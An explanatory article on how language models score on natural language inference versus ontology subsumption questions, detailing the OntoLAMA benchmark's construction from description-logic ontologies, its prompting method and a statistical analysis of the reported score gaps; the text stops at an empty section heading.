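# Formal Background Knowledge and Natural Language Entailment in Language Models: What the Gap Between Them Shows

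## What are textual entailment and formal background knowledge?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An ontology, in computer science, is a formal description of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them, written so that a computer can draw inferences from it. Both involve entailment, or what follows from what, but NLI relies on the judgement of human readers and an ontology on the rules of a logic. Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have scored higher on NLI than on questions drawn from ontologies. In *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the same models on a standard NLI benchmark and on OntoLAMA, a set of entailment questions they made from ontologies. They concluded that the models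 encoded less background knowledge of the ontologies. How well the scores support that conclusion depends on what each test requires and on what a model could have learned from text.

### What a language model learns from text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context. Training hides a word from the network, compares the network's prediction with the word the writer used, and adjusts the network's parameters to make that word more probable. No one labels the sentences as true or false. A model that can complete "Dante was born in" with "Florence" learned to do so because it lowered the model's error on text about Dante.

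A generative model, such as those of the GPT family, predicts each word from the words before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of a whole text:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

Such a model generates text by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. A masked model fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides. Later masked models followed BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT's training procedure selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaces most of them with a marker and a few with random tokens, and leaves the rest unchanged. The model has to predict the originals. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept this task, dropped a second one in which BERT judged whether two passages belonged together, and trained for longer on over 160 gigabytes of English text, about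 ten times as much as BERT used.

He and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a model that is good at filling in missing words but does not generate text. To get a yes-or-no answer from it, an experimenter writes a sentence with a gap where "yes" or "no" would go and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. Today's chat assistants are generative models, so an experimenter can ask them directly.

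### Natural language inference

An NLI question consists of a premise and a hypothesis. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the three labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an *entailment*. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is *neutral*, since it may or may not be true of the same scene. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a *contradiction*. Even the easy first case requires the background knowledge that dogs are animals and fields are outdoors.

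Those sentences come from the instructions for building the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). Bowman and colleagues showed about 2,500 paid online workers captions from a collection of photographs, without the pictures. For each caption, a worker wrote one alternative that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, "using only the caption and what you know about the world". This produced 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more people also labelled the pair, and the majority of the five votes became the official answer. At least three of the five agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%.

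Captions also resolved an ambiguity about when two sentences contradict each other. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. When both describe one photograph, the worker can usually assume they are.

The drawback was a narrow range of language, mostly short descriptions of visible scenes. Williams, Nangia and Bowman therefore repeated the exercise in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), using premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs, and He and colleagues drew their NLI benchmark from it. The instructions and the level of agreement were nearly the same as before, with all five labels matching for 58.2% of the pairs checked. One pair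 has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian." and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The official label is neutral, though not every annotator chose it.

Such disagreement is to be expected when entailment is judged by what ordinary readers would infer. In linguistics, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, contrasts this with the looser notion used in the RTE challenges, a series of contests that preceded SNLI ("recognising textual entailment" is an older name for much the same task). The guidelines for the second contest counted a hypothesis as entailed if "typically, a human reading t would infer that h is most likely true", where t is the text and h the hypothesis. In one pair, the text placed a man's office in Century City,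 and annotators had to disregard the unlikely possibility that he never went there and worked somewhere else. Annotators could also assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO, a CEO is an employee and an employee is a person. The instructions for SNLI and MNLI used the word "definitely" for what counts as correct, which sounds stricter, but the judges were still ordinary readers using what they knew about the world.

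NLI was for some years a leading measure of language understanding, but developers of large models then mostly stopped reporting it. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found an NLI score in only one major release, GPT-3's. They also examined 40 MNLI questions that Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B had got wrong according to the dataset's labels, and found some room for interpretation in every one. So for the highest-scoring models, an NLI score partly measures agreement with a majority of annotators.

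### Ontologies and description logic

An ontology is made of axioms, statements that its authors take to be true of their domain. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012), in *A Description Logic Primer*, introduce the building blocks with a family. A *concept*, such as Parent, stands for a set of individuals. A *role*, such as parentOf, stands for a relation between two individuals, and a name such as julia stands for a single one. The axiom

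Mother ⊑ Parent

states that every mother is a parent. This relation is called *subsumption*, and C ⊑ D means in general that every instance of concept C is an instance of concept D. Description logics are a family of logics for building concepts out of other concepts and roles, with precise rules for what follows from what. One of them underlies OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium maintains as a standard.

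Experts write most ontologies, which cover subjects such as genes, diseases, plants or law. *OntoURL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ontologies from knowledge graphs, which mostly hold facts about individual things. Knowledge graphs usually store facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the triple (London, capitalOf, UK) expresses the fact that London is the capital of the UK.

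For a case that does not fit, He and colleagues turn to arthritis, an arthropathy (a disease of a joint) with an inflammatory morphology. In description logic they write:

Arthritis ⊑ Arthropathy ⊓ ∃hasMorphology.Inflammatory

The sign ⊓ means "and". The expression beginning with ∃ covers everything that has at least one inflammatory morphology. The axiom therefore means that every case of arthritis is an arthropathy and has some inflammatory morphology. Arthritis and Arthropathy are *atomic* concepts, which are single names, while the whole right-hand side is a *complex* concept.

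A single triple holds one relation and one object, so it can state that arthritis is a kind of arthropathy or that it has an inflammatory morphology, but not both. Two triples can state both, but (arthritis, hasMorphology, inflammatory) still leaves open whether every case shows inflammation or only the typical one. A full definition, which replaces ⊑ with ≡ ("has exactly the same instances as"), is even harder to express in triples because it adds the converse, that any arthropathy with an inflammatory morphology is arthritis. The converse cannot be split into separate facts, because neither condition is enough by itself to conclude that something is arthritis.

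### What it means for an ontology to entail something

The meaning of these formulas comes from set theory. An *interpretation* I picks a non-empty collection of individuals and assigns to each concept C a set I(C) of them, and to each role a set of pairs. The axiom C ⊑ D holds in I if I(C) is a subset of I(D). An interpretation in which every axiom of an ontology O holds is a *model* of O (no relation to a language model), and one can picture it as a state of the world that fits everything the authors wrote. Then O entails C ⊑ D, in symbols O ⊨ C ⊑ D, exactly when

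I(C) ⊆ I(D) for every model I of O.

One model in which some C is not a D is enough to defeat the entailment.

Zhang and colleagues give an example that they attribute to the Plant Ontology. Its axioms make the testa a kind of seed coat, the seed coat a kind of seed, and the seed a kind of plant embryo. In every model of these axioms, each set is contained in the next, so the ontology entails that a testa is a plant embryo. A botanist would object to the axioms, because a seed coat is part of a seed and not a kind of seed, but the inference from them is still valid.

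There are infinitely many models, so they cannot be checked one by one. A *reasoner* is a program that instead uses rules of deduction to compute what the axioms entail, and for the logic behind OWL there are procedures that always terminate with the right answer. The reasoner does not use the meanings of concept names, so it would return the same results if each name were consistently replaced with a random string. A language model that has to judge a subsumption without seeing the axioms has only the names to work from. *Formal background knowledge* is what an ontology states or entails about its concepts, when a language model must supply it from training rather than from the prompt.

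Logical entailment is stricter than textual entailment in that it allows no exceptions, however unlikely. It also depends only on stated axioms. An NLI annotator may use the knowledge that dogs are animals without anyone having written it down, but an ontology without a chain of axioms from Dog to Animal does not entail it. New information can also overturn a textual entailment. A reader who learns that the man with the office in Century City has worked from home for years will withdraw the earlier conclusion. In description logic, a new axiom can add consequences but never removes any.

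What an ontology leaves out is unknown, and this is the *open world assumption*. He and colleagues imagine an ontology with a single axiom:

Paella ⊑ ∃hasIngredient.Chicken

Suppose an ontology's only axiom is that every paella contains some chicken. In some models of this axiom every paella also contains chorizo, and in others none does, so the ontology doesn't entail whether any paella contains chorizo. Ontologies leave such questions open under the open-world assumption, whereas a database that uses the closed-world assumption would treat the missing entry as a "no". This makes it harder to build a test from an ontology, because a reasoner can prove many true subsumptions, but its failure to derive C ⊑ D does not show that C ⊑ D is false.

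### Language models as knowledge bases

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) popularized testing language models as stores of facts with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* and its test, LAMA. They took triples from existing collections, wrote templates by hand for most of the relations, and left the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ___". The model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for each blank without being trained for the task. It was counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the correct word first.

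The best model, BERT-large, put the right word first 32.3% of the time on a set of 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. A conventional program for extracting facts from text scored 33.8%, but it was given sentences known to express the facts and generous help with matching names. BERT-large scored 74.5% on relations that pair each subject with one object, such as capitals, but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations, such as diplomatic ties between countries.

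These figures are old and come from a model of 340 million parameters. Petroni and colleagues saw the scores as a lower bound, because a different template might have drawn out more knowledge. They also acknowledged that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without understanding the sentences. One item in their sample, "English bulldog is a subclass of", is a subsumption. BERT-large ranked "dogs" first, "breeds" second and the expected "dog" third, which counts as a miss although the model was clearly close.

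A later review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), gives more reason for caution. It describes experiments in which BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt. Models have since learned to answer questions directly, and recent papers repeatedly identify rare subjects as a weakness. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) and *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) both treat rare subjects as the hard case, though they cite studies from 2023 and 2024 as support.

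It is harder to treat a language model as a knowledge base for formal concepts than for facts like Dante's birthplace. A model can answer "Florence" because that name often appears with Dante's. But "Every arthritis is an arthropathy with an inflammatory morphology" is a claim about all cases, including those that no text mentions, and changing a single word such as "some", "only" or "not" can change the answer. Complex concepts often have no name, so they don't fit in a one-word blank. The phrase that describes one may never have occurred in the training text, so the model has to work out its meaning from the parts. An ontology can also entail many subsumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, if every CEO is an employee and every employee is a person, then every CEO is a person. For their own test, He and colleagues asked models to judge whether "x is a D" follows from "x is a C", rather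 than to fill in a missing name.

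## How is an ontology turned into an entailment test?

He and colleagues call their task *subsumption inference* (SI). Each question has the form of an NLI question, with "x is a C" as the premise and "x is a D" as the hypothesis, but the model only decides whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis. OntoLAMA contains about 2.15 million such questions, which a program generated from four ontologies.

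### The four ontologies

Schema.org is a general vocabulary for structured data on web pages. The Disease Ontology (DOID) classifies human diseases, FoodOn covers food products, their sources and their nutrition, and the Gene Ontology (GO) describes genes and their functions in fine detail. He and colleagues used the 2022 releases. In the table, a "definition" is an axiom A ≡ C where A is a single name and C is a complex concept. An atomic question pairs two named concepts, and a complex question has a complex concept on one side.

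| Ontology | Named concepts | Definitions | Atomic questions (training / development / test) | Complex questions (training / development / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema.org | 894 | – | 808 / 404 / 2,830 | – |
| DOID | 11,157 | – | 90,500 / 11,312 / 11,314 | – |
| FoodOn | 30,995 | 2,383 | 768,486 / 96,060 / 96,062 | 3,754 / 1,850 / 13,080 |
| GO | 43,303 | 11,456 | 772,870 / 96,608 / 96,610 | 72,318 / 9,040 / 9,040 |

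Only FoodOn and GO had enough definitions for a set of complex questions. The test split contains 70% of the questions in the two smallest sets, because most experiments needed only a few training examples.

To clean the ontologies, He and colleagues first removed obsolete concepts, along with a FoodOn leftover called "stupidType", and split run-together names such as "APIReference" into words. They also removed the concept Disease from DOID because it is just below the root of the hierarchy and would have filled the test with questions about whether a particular disease is a disease.

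### Positive pairs

The positive pairs are subsumptions that the ontology entails. A reasoner finds them, and He and colleagues call for one that is proven to be sound and complete, meaning that it derives everything that follows from the axioms and nothing else. The *OntoLAMA* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, shows one such pair from GO, with "ctpase activity" as the narrower concept and "ribonucleoside triphosphate phosphatase activity" as the broader one. CTP is a ribonucleoside triphosphate, so an enzyme that splits CTP does what the broader name describes. A biochemist can work this out from the names, but a model has to have learned it from text.

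Half of the questions in every set are positive, so FoodOn has about 480,000 atomic positives, or about fifteen per concept. Editors usually give a concept only one or two direct parents, so most of these pairs must link a concept to a more distant ancestor that the reasoner inferred through a chain of axioms.

### Negative pairs and assumed disjointness

Because of the open world assumption, a pair cannot serve as a negative just because the reasoner fails to derive the subsumption. For the ontology to rule out C ⊑ D, every model of the axioms would have to contain some individual that is a C and not a D. Axioms seldom guarantee that. The nearest thing modellers write is a *disjointness* axiom,

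C ⊓ D ⊑ ⊥

where ⊥ is the concept with no instances. It means that nothing is both a C and a D. If there are any Cs at all, then some C is not a D, and "x is a C" does not entail "x is a D".

But modellers rarely write disjointness axioms. In *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models*, Crum, De Santis and colleagues (2024) cite a survey of 1,275 ontologies in which only 97 contained any. They suggest that the information is so obvious to people that experts forget the logic does not include it. For example, people know that a fish is not a mammal, but without a disjointness axiom a reasoner allows something to be both. DBpedia, a large general ontology built by volunteers, has that axiom but only 22 other disjointness axioms.

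An older remedy, the *strong disjointness assumption*, treats all direct subclasses of the same class as disjoint. This fails when the subclasses overlap. In a family ontology, Parent and Woman could both be direct subclasses of Person, and Mother would be a subclass of both.

He and colleagues proposed a more careful rule. Two concepts C and D are *assumed to be disjoint* in an ontology O if

1. C and D are both satisfiable in O ∪ {C ⊓ D ⊑ ⊥}, and
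2. there is no named concept A in O such that O ⊨ A ⊑ C and O ⊨ A ⊑ D.

A concept is *satisfiable* if it has an instance in at least one model of the axioms. To check the first condition, a program adds the disjointness axiom to the ontology and runs the reasoner to see whether C or D becomes unsatisfiable. If O entails C ⊑ D, any C would have to be both a D and not a D, so there could be no Cs and the pair fails.

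The concepts Parent and Woman show why the second condition is needed. They meet the first condition, since a world in which no woman is a parent can still contain fathers and childless women. But it cannot contain mothers, and an ontology with a concept Mother is presumably meant to allow for some. *Ontology Reasoning*, part of the documentation for DeepOnto, the software He and colleagues released, gives a real example from DOID. Two concepts both remain satisfiable when the program declares them disjoint, but the program rejects the pair because they share a descendant.

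The first condition is slow to check in a large ontology, because the reasoner has to start again with a new axiom for every candidate pair. In practice, a faster option is to check that O entails neither C ⊑ D nor D ⊑ C, and that no named individual in O is an instance of both C and D. The ban on common descendants still applies. He and colleagues say only that concepts passing these checks are "likely to be satisfiable", since a contradiction may appear only when the reasoner processes the new axiom. DeepOnto uses the faster version by default to sample atomic negatives.

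Neither version proves that C ⊑ D is false. If the editors of an ontology left out a true subsumption, the pair may pass the check and get the wrong label. An overlap that no one has named is a less serious problem. If an ontology has concepts for frozen food and organic food but none for food that is both, the rule wrongly treats the two as disjoint, but the label is still right because not every frozen food is organic.

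The same problem arises in some methods that represent an ontology's concepts as regions or points in a mathematical space. In *Enhancing Geometric Ontology Embeddings*, Mashkova, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2024) criticised several of these methods for not distinguishing unprovable statements from provably false ones.

### Soft and hard negatives

The atomic questions use two kinds of negative. A *soft* negative pairs two concepts chosen at random from the whole ontology. A *hard* negative pairs two siblings, which share a parent and so are closer in meaning. Both kinds must pass the check for assumed disjointness. He and colleagues drew equal numbers of each, then discarded pairs at random until there were as many negatives as positives.

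Judging a sibling pair can require a lot of expertise, or a guess at what the editors intended. Crum and colleagues point out that FoodOn declares the arabica coffee plant disjoint from *Camellia sinensis*, the plant used for black tea, and that whether two such plants should be disjoint depends on the ontology's purpose. Soft negatives require much less expertise or guesswork. A model that could only detect whether two names belong to the same topic would get the positives and soft negatives right and the hard negatives wrong, scoring around 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

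The rule excludes reversed subsumption pairs from the negatives. "x is an arthropathy" does not entail "x is an arthritis", so this pair would be a good test of whether a model knows which concept is broader. But because one concept subsumes the other, the pair fails the disjointness check. A model can therefore score just as well on OntoLAMA without knowing which concept is broader, as long as it recognises that one includes the other.

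### Complex questions

The complex questions start from definitions. If A ≡ C, then everything that falls under A also falls under C, and C falls under everything that is above A. The positives therefore pair a narrower concept than A with C, or pair C with a broader concept than A. For the negatives, He and colleagues corrupt the definition by replacing one of its concepts or relations with another at random. Their example begins with

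SunflowerSeed ≡ Seed ⊓ ∃derivesFrom.HelianthusAnnuus

where *Helianthus annuus* is the Latin name of the sunflower. Replacing Seed with Fruit on the right-hand side gives a new complex concept. If this concept and SunflowerSeed pass the check for assumed disjointness, the false subsumption

SunflowerSeed ⊑ Fruit ⊓ ∃derivesFrom.HelianthusAnnuus

can go into the test as a negative. The two sides can also change places, so that the complex concept is in the premise.

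The question is difficult because most of the corrupted definition is still true of sunflower seeds, so a model can't reject it on the grounds that the two sides are unrelated. The example also shows how much the right answer depends on the ontology, because a botanist would call the striped "seed" in its shell a fruit with a seed inside.

Some corruptions produce concepts that are merely odd, such as the premise of one FoodOn negative, "ham and cheese sandwich that derives from some lima bean (whole)", which is paired with the hypothesis "lima bean substance". The original definition applies the same lima bean condition to a different concept, which was randomly replaced with the sandwich. People do not write about such sandwiches, so a model would have to answer from the parts of the phrase.

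To limit repetition, the program took at most four positives and four negatives from each definition.

### From formula to English

A named concept already has an English label, but a formula needs translating. He and colleagues wrote a *recursive verbaliser* for this, a program that breaks a formula into its smallest parts, puts those into English and then joins the phrases according to fixed rules. "Recursive" means that it applies the same rules at every level, however deeply one expression is nested in another. The main rules are:

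| Formula | English |
|---|---|
| a named concept or a relation | its label |
| ¬C | "not C" |
| ∃r.C | "something that r some C" |
| ∀r.C | "something that r only C" |
| C ⊓ D | "C and D" |
| C ⊔ D | "C or D" |

When ⊓ joins a named concept to an expression that begins with "something that", the name replaces "something". Relations get small grammatical fixes, such as changing "characteristic of" to "is characteristic of".

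He (2024), in *Language Models for Ontology Engineering*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on OntoLAMA, uses this formula as an illustration:

FoodProduct ⊓ ∃derivesFrom.(InvertebrateAnimal ⊔ VertebrateAnimal)

The verbaliser first splits it at ⊓, which leaves FoodProduct on one side and the ∃ expression on the other. It then splits the ∃ expression into the relation and the bracket, and the bracket into two names. From there it works back up:

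1. The names and the relation become "food product", "derives from", "invertebrate animal" and "vertebrate animal".
2. The rule for ⊔ gives "invertebrate animal or vertebrate animal".
3. The rule for ∃ gives "something that derives from some invertebrate animal or vertebrate animal".
4. The rule for ⊓ puts "food product" in place of "something", and the result is "food product that derives from some invertebrate animal or vertebrate animal".

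Another rule shortens repetitive formulas by merging conditions that use the same relation. He and colleagues turn ∃derivesFrom.Cattle ⊓ ∃derivesFrom.Sheep into ∃derivesFrom.(Cattle ⊓ Sheep). This changes the meaning, since the original formula describes a product that comes from both cattle and sheep, such as mixed mince, while the merged one describes a product of some animal that is both. The merge is harmless here only because the resulting English, "something that derives from some cattle and sheep", is less exact than the formula, and most readers will take it in the original sense.

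The output is not always good English. For example, FoodOn's concept of an apple without its peel becomes "apple (whole or parts) and not something that has part some apple peel". In the thesis, He concedes that natural phrasing is hard to guarantee because editors name relations in many different ways, and suggests using a chatbot to fix awkward names beforehand. Users of the software can also correct a name by hand, as DeepOnto's *Verbalise Ontology Concepts* explains. The rules also leave out some OWL constructions, including numerical conditions such as "at least three".

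### Getting a yes or no from the model

Since RoBERTa answers by filling a gap, He and colleagues put both concepts into a sentence with a gap between them, using a pattern that Schick and Schütze had devised for textual entailment in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020). There are two templates, where V(C) is the English for C:

- T₁: It is a V(C)? ___, it is a V(D).
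- T₂: "It is a V(C)"? ___, "it is a V(D)".

The article changes to "an" before a vowel and disappears before "something". With the pair from GO, the first template reads "It is a ctpase activity? ___, it is a ribonucleoside triphosphate phosphatase activity." If the model prefers "Yes" in the gap, this counts as a judgment that the subsumption holds. He and colleagues also tried the more direct wording "C is a kind of D" in pilot experiments, but it worked less well.

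They used three sets of *label words*, the words that count as an answer:

| Set | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | Yes | No |
| L₂ | Right | Wrong |
| L₃ | Yes, Right | No, Wrong |

The model represents the gap as a list of numbers, the vector **m**, and each word w in its vocabulary as another vector **w**. The product **w** · **m** is the score of that word, and a higher score means that the word fits the gap better. For a question x and an answer y, either positive or negative, the probability is

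P(y | x) = Σ_{w ∈ L[y]} exp(**w** · **m**) / Σ_{v ∈ L} exp(**v** · **m**)

where L[y] contains the label words for y and L contains all the label words in the set. The exponential function turns every score into a positive number, and the division makes the two answers add up to 1.

Suppose "Yes" scores 2, "No" scores 1, "Right" scores 0 and "Wrong" scores 0.5. With L₁, the probability of a positive answer is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. With L₂, it is about 0.38, so the answer changes to negative. With L₃, the numerator is e² + e⁰ and the denominator covers all four words, which gives a probability of about 0.66.

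The formula ignores every word outside the set, so a model that gives the highest probability to "maybe" is still assigned a yes or a no. The formula also doesn't correct for a general preference for one answer. If "Yes" is more common than "No" in such places, a model may favour it whatever the concepts are.

Two templates and three sets of label words make six combinations. In the zero-shot setting, where the model gets no training examples, the reported score is the average accuracy over all six. In the K-shot settings, the model trains on K examples of each answer, and another K of each are used to pick the best version of the model during training. He and colleagues ran each combination with three random choices of examples, which makes eighteen runs for each value of K.

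### The comparison set

To find out how the same models do on ordinary NLI, He and colleagues made a two-answer version of MNLI called biMNLI. They removed the neutral pairs, then discarded surplus pairs to leave equal numbers of entailments and contradictions. They used a tenth of the training data as the development set. They also merged MNLI's "matched" evaluation set, whose genres occur in the training data, with its "mismatched" set, whose genres do not. biMNLI has 235,622 pairs for training, 26,180 for development and 12,906 for testing.

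The test pairs in biMNLI probably come from MNLI's validation sets, also called development sets. Williams and colleagues published the official test sets without labels, but the validation sets on Hugging Face have labels and contain 9,815 matched and 9,832 mismatched pairs. Two thirds of that total is about 13,100, close to the size of biMNLI's test set.

In one positive pair, the premise names Los Angeles and Salt Lake City among the growing cities of the American West at the turn of the 19th century. The hypothesis is "Salt Lake City was booming in the early 19th century." Because these are already complete sentences, the templates leave out "It is a" and put the gap between them, after removing the final punctuation.

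Much of the procedure is the same for both tests. Each has two possible answers in equal numbers, so that guessing gives 50%. The models, the label words, the probability formula and the numbers of training examples are also the same, and the templates differ only in the added "It is a". The questions themselves differ in several ways:

| | Subsumption inference | biMNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | A reasoner for positives, assumed disjointness for negatives | The judgement of human annotators |
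| A negative pair | Two concepts with no known overlap | A premise and a sentence someone wrote to be false of it |
| Premise | A concept's name, or a phrase built from several names | A passage of text, 22.3 words long on average in MNLI as a whole |
| Wording | Editors' labels, joined by rules | Sentences that people wrote or spoke |
| Subject matter | Web data, diseases, food and genes | Ten genres of general American English |

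The length of the premise affects how much a model has to know beforehand. The passage about Salt Lake City contains most of what is needed to judge the hypothesis, but "ctpase activity" gives only what a reader can infer from the name. The subjects also differ in difficulty, because Williams and colleagues avoided genres that would be too hard for untrained annotators, whereas the editors of GO write for biologists.

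Removing neutral pairs affected biMNLI and OntoLAMA differently. In biMNLI, every negative is meant to be a contradiction. He and colleagues also left a neutral class out of subsumption inference, because two concepts in an ontology may be related in ways no axiom records. But the rule for negatives can still admit overlapping concepts, such as frozen food and organic food. An NLI annotator told that something is a frozen food would label "it is an organic food" neutral. In OntoLAMA the pair would count as negative, and the correct way to complete "It is a frozen food? ___, it is an organic food" would be "No", as if a frozen food could not be organic.

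## How large was the measured gap, and how far did a few examples close it?

Without any training examples, RoBERTa-large answered 68.7% of the biMNLI questions correctly, and between 50.4% and 61.7% of the questions in the six subsumption sets. The smaller RoBERTa-base scored 62.5% on biMNLI and 48.7% to 56.4% on subsumption. The table compares these scores with those He and colleagues obtained after training on K examples of each answer. All figures are percentages, with standard deviations in brackets for K = 0, and "full" means training on every training question in the set.

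| Test | Base, K=0 | K=4 | K=32 | K=128 | Large, K=0 | K=4 | K=32 | K=128 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| biMNLI | 62.5 (6.5) | 67.6 | 78.8 | 85.1 | 68.7 (6.2) | 78.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Schema.org, atomic | 56.4 (3.6) | 62.9 | 84.3 | 91.1 | 61.7 (7.2) | 69.4 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| DOID, atomic | 53.3 (4.0) | 61.8 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 59.8 (5.4) | 74.0 | 92.3 | 93.4 | 97.8 |
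| FoodOn, atomic | 54.6 (4.4) | 62.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 60.1 (8.8) | 71.6 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 98.7 |
| GO, atomic | 49.0 (2.4) | 65.2 | 84.6 | 89.0 | 54.6 (1.9) | 67.6 | 87.7 | 91.0 | 98.1 |
| FoodOn, complex | 55.9 (3.6) | 62.4 | 77.0 | 85.5 | 56.1 (1.9) | 64.1 | 80.8 | 88.4 | 95.8 |
| GO, complex | 48.7 (3.1) | 52.2 | 76.4 | 86.9 | 50.4 (0.6) | 56.9 | 81.6 | 90.2 | 98.8 |

The article contains two versions of the scores for complex questions. The table uses the version that He repeats in the thesis. The other differs by at most three points at K = 0.

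For the large model, the gap between biMNLI and subsumption is smallest for Schema.org, at 7.0 points, and largest for GO's complex questions, at 18.3. The base model's gap is also smallest and largest on these two sets, at 6.1 and 13.8 points. The 18.3-point gap is close to the largest possible, because the large model's score of 50.4% on those questions is about what guessing would give.

Both models did better on biMNLI than on each of the six subsumption sets, so all twelve comparisons go in the same direction. These comparisons aren't independent evidence, because all six gaps for a model are measured from the same biMNLI score. If the prompts happened to suit biMNLI unusually well, all six gaps would be too large.

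### The spread across prompts

The standard deviations at K = 0 show how much the score varied across the six prompts, each a different combination of template and label words. For FoodOn's atomic questions, the large model averaged 60.1% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. At least one prompt must therefore have scored either about 52% or less, which is close to guessing, or about 68% or more, which is level with the model's biMNLI average.

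Sampling error is something else. It arises because a test has a limited number of questions, and for an accuracy p on n questions the standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is about 0.16 points for FoodOn's 96,062 atomic test questions, so the spread across prompts is more than fifty times as large. It is about 0.9 points for the 2,830 Schema.org test questions and about 1.0 for the gap between Schema.org and biMNLI. The 7.0-point gap is therefore seven standard errors wide, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats anything above five as beyond doubt. This standard error is somewhat too small, because the Schema.org questions draw on only 894 concepts and many of the questions must overlap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction for questions that come in related groups. But even if the standard error were twice as large, the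 gap would still be more than three standard errors wide.

The Schema.org gap would probably appear again with new questions from Schema.org, but it's less clear that it would with new prompts. If the six prompts were a random sample of all the prompts He and colleagues might have written, the standard error of the gap would rise to about 3.9 points. The gap would then be only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. FoodOn's atomic gap of 8.6 points is almost exactly at the threshold, and the gaps for GO and for both complex sets are well above it, at roughly five to seven standard errors. These estimates are rough at best, because He and colleagues didn't draw the prompts at random and the third set of label words only combines the other two.

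A better check would compare the two tests prompt by prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this kind of paired comparison for two models that answer the same questions. Here the questions differ but the prompts are almost the same, so one could subtract the Schema.org score from the biMNLI score for each of the six prompts and see how much the differences vary. He and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations, from which the standard deviation of the differences could be anywhere from 1.0 to 13.4 points. It would be lowest if the prompts that suit one test also suit the other, and biMNLI would then lead by about 7 points whatever the prompt. It would be highest if the prompts that raise one score lower the other, in which case the Schema.org subsumption score might well be the higher one with some prompts.

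Newer models seem to depend less on the wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried twelve prompts on seven models and traced much of the variation between prompts to the scoring method. One method they criticise compares the probabilities of a few fixed answers, as the OntoLAMA experiments did. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of multiple-choice science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts. When a second language model marked Gemma's written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. RoBERTa does not write answers, so He and colleagues could not have scored it that way.

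### Training on a few examples

A little training raised scores on both tests, but subsumption scores rose much faster. At K = 16 (32 training questions), RoBERTa-base had gained 11.8 points on biMNLI and between 23 and 30 points on the four atomic subsumption sets, which put all four ahead of biMNLI. Their lead was between 5.5 and 10.2 points at K = 32, and by K = 128 the two complex sets were slightly ahead as well.

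The large model's ontology scores started further below its biMNLI score, and some of these gaps grew at first. Four examples of each answer (K = 4) added 9.4 points to its biMNLI score but only 6.5 to its score on GO's complex questions, which widened that gap to 21.2 points. From K = 8 onwards, the gaps mostly narrowed. At K = 64, its scores on all four atomic sets were within two points of its biMNLI score, and those on DOID and FoodOn were slightly above it.

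Training also made the prompt matter less. The large model's standard deviation on FoodOn's atomic questions fell from 8.8 points at K = 0 to 0.5 at K = 128, although the later figure also includes the effect of choosing different examples. *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (2021) likewise found that the choice of prompt is extremely important only for models without such training. The base model's lead on subsumption at K = 32, where the standard deviations are between 1.1 and 2.5 points, is therefore more secure than the smallest zero-shot gaps in the other direction.

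With full training, the large model scored 97.5% on biMNLI and 95.4% to 98.8% on subsumption. He and colleagues ran this setting once per dataset, with a single prompt, to estimate the best score the model could reach. The lowest subsumption score was on Schema.org, which has only 808 training questions. FoodOn has 768,486 atomic questions for training, so each of its concepts appears in about fifty on average. With that much training data, the score is mostly a measure of how well a model can learn an ontology from labelled pairs, and very little of what it knew beforehand.

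A model that scores high on OntoLAMA after training may still be unable to complete an unfinished ontology. In OntoLAMA, a model answers yes or no on a balanced set of pairs, whereas, as He notes in the thesis, researchers usually judge ontology completion by how highly a system ranks the right candidates. In *Ontology Completion with Natural Language Inference and Concept Embeddings*, Li, Bailleux and Bouraoui (2024) built a benchmark for ontology completion and found it very hard for large language models, even after fine-tuning.

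### Complex concepts and specialist subjects

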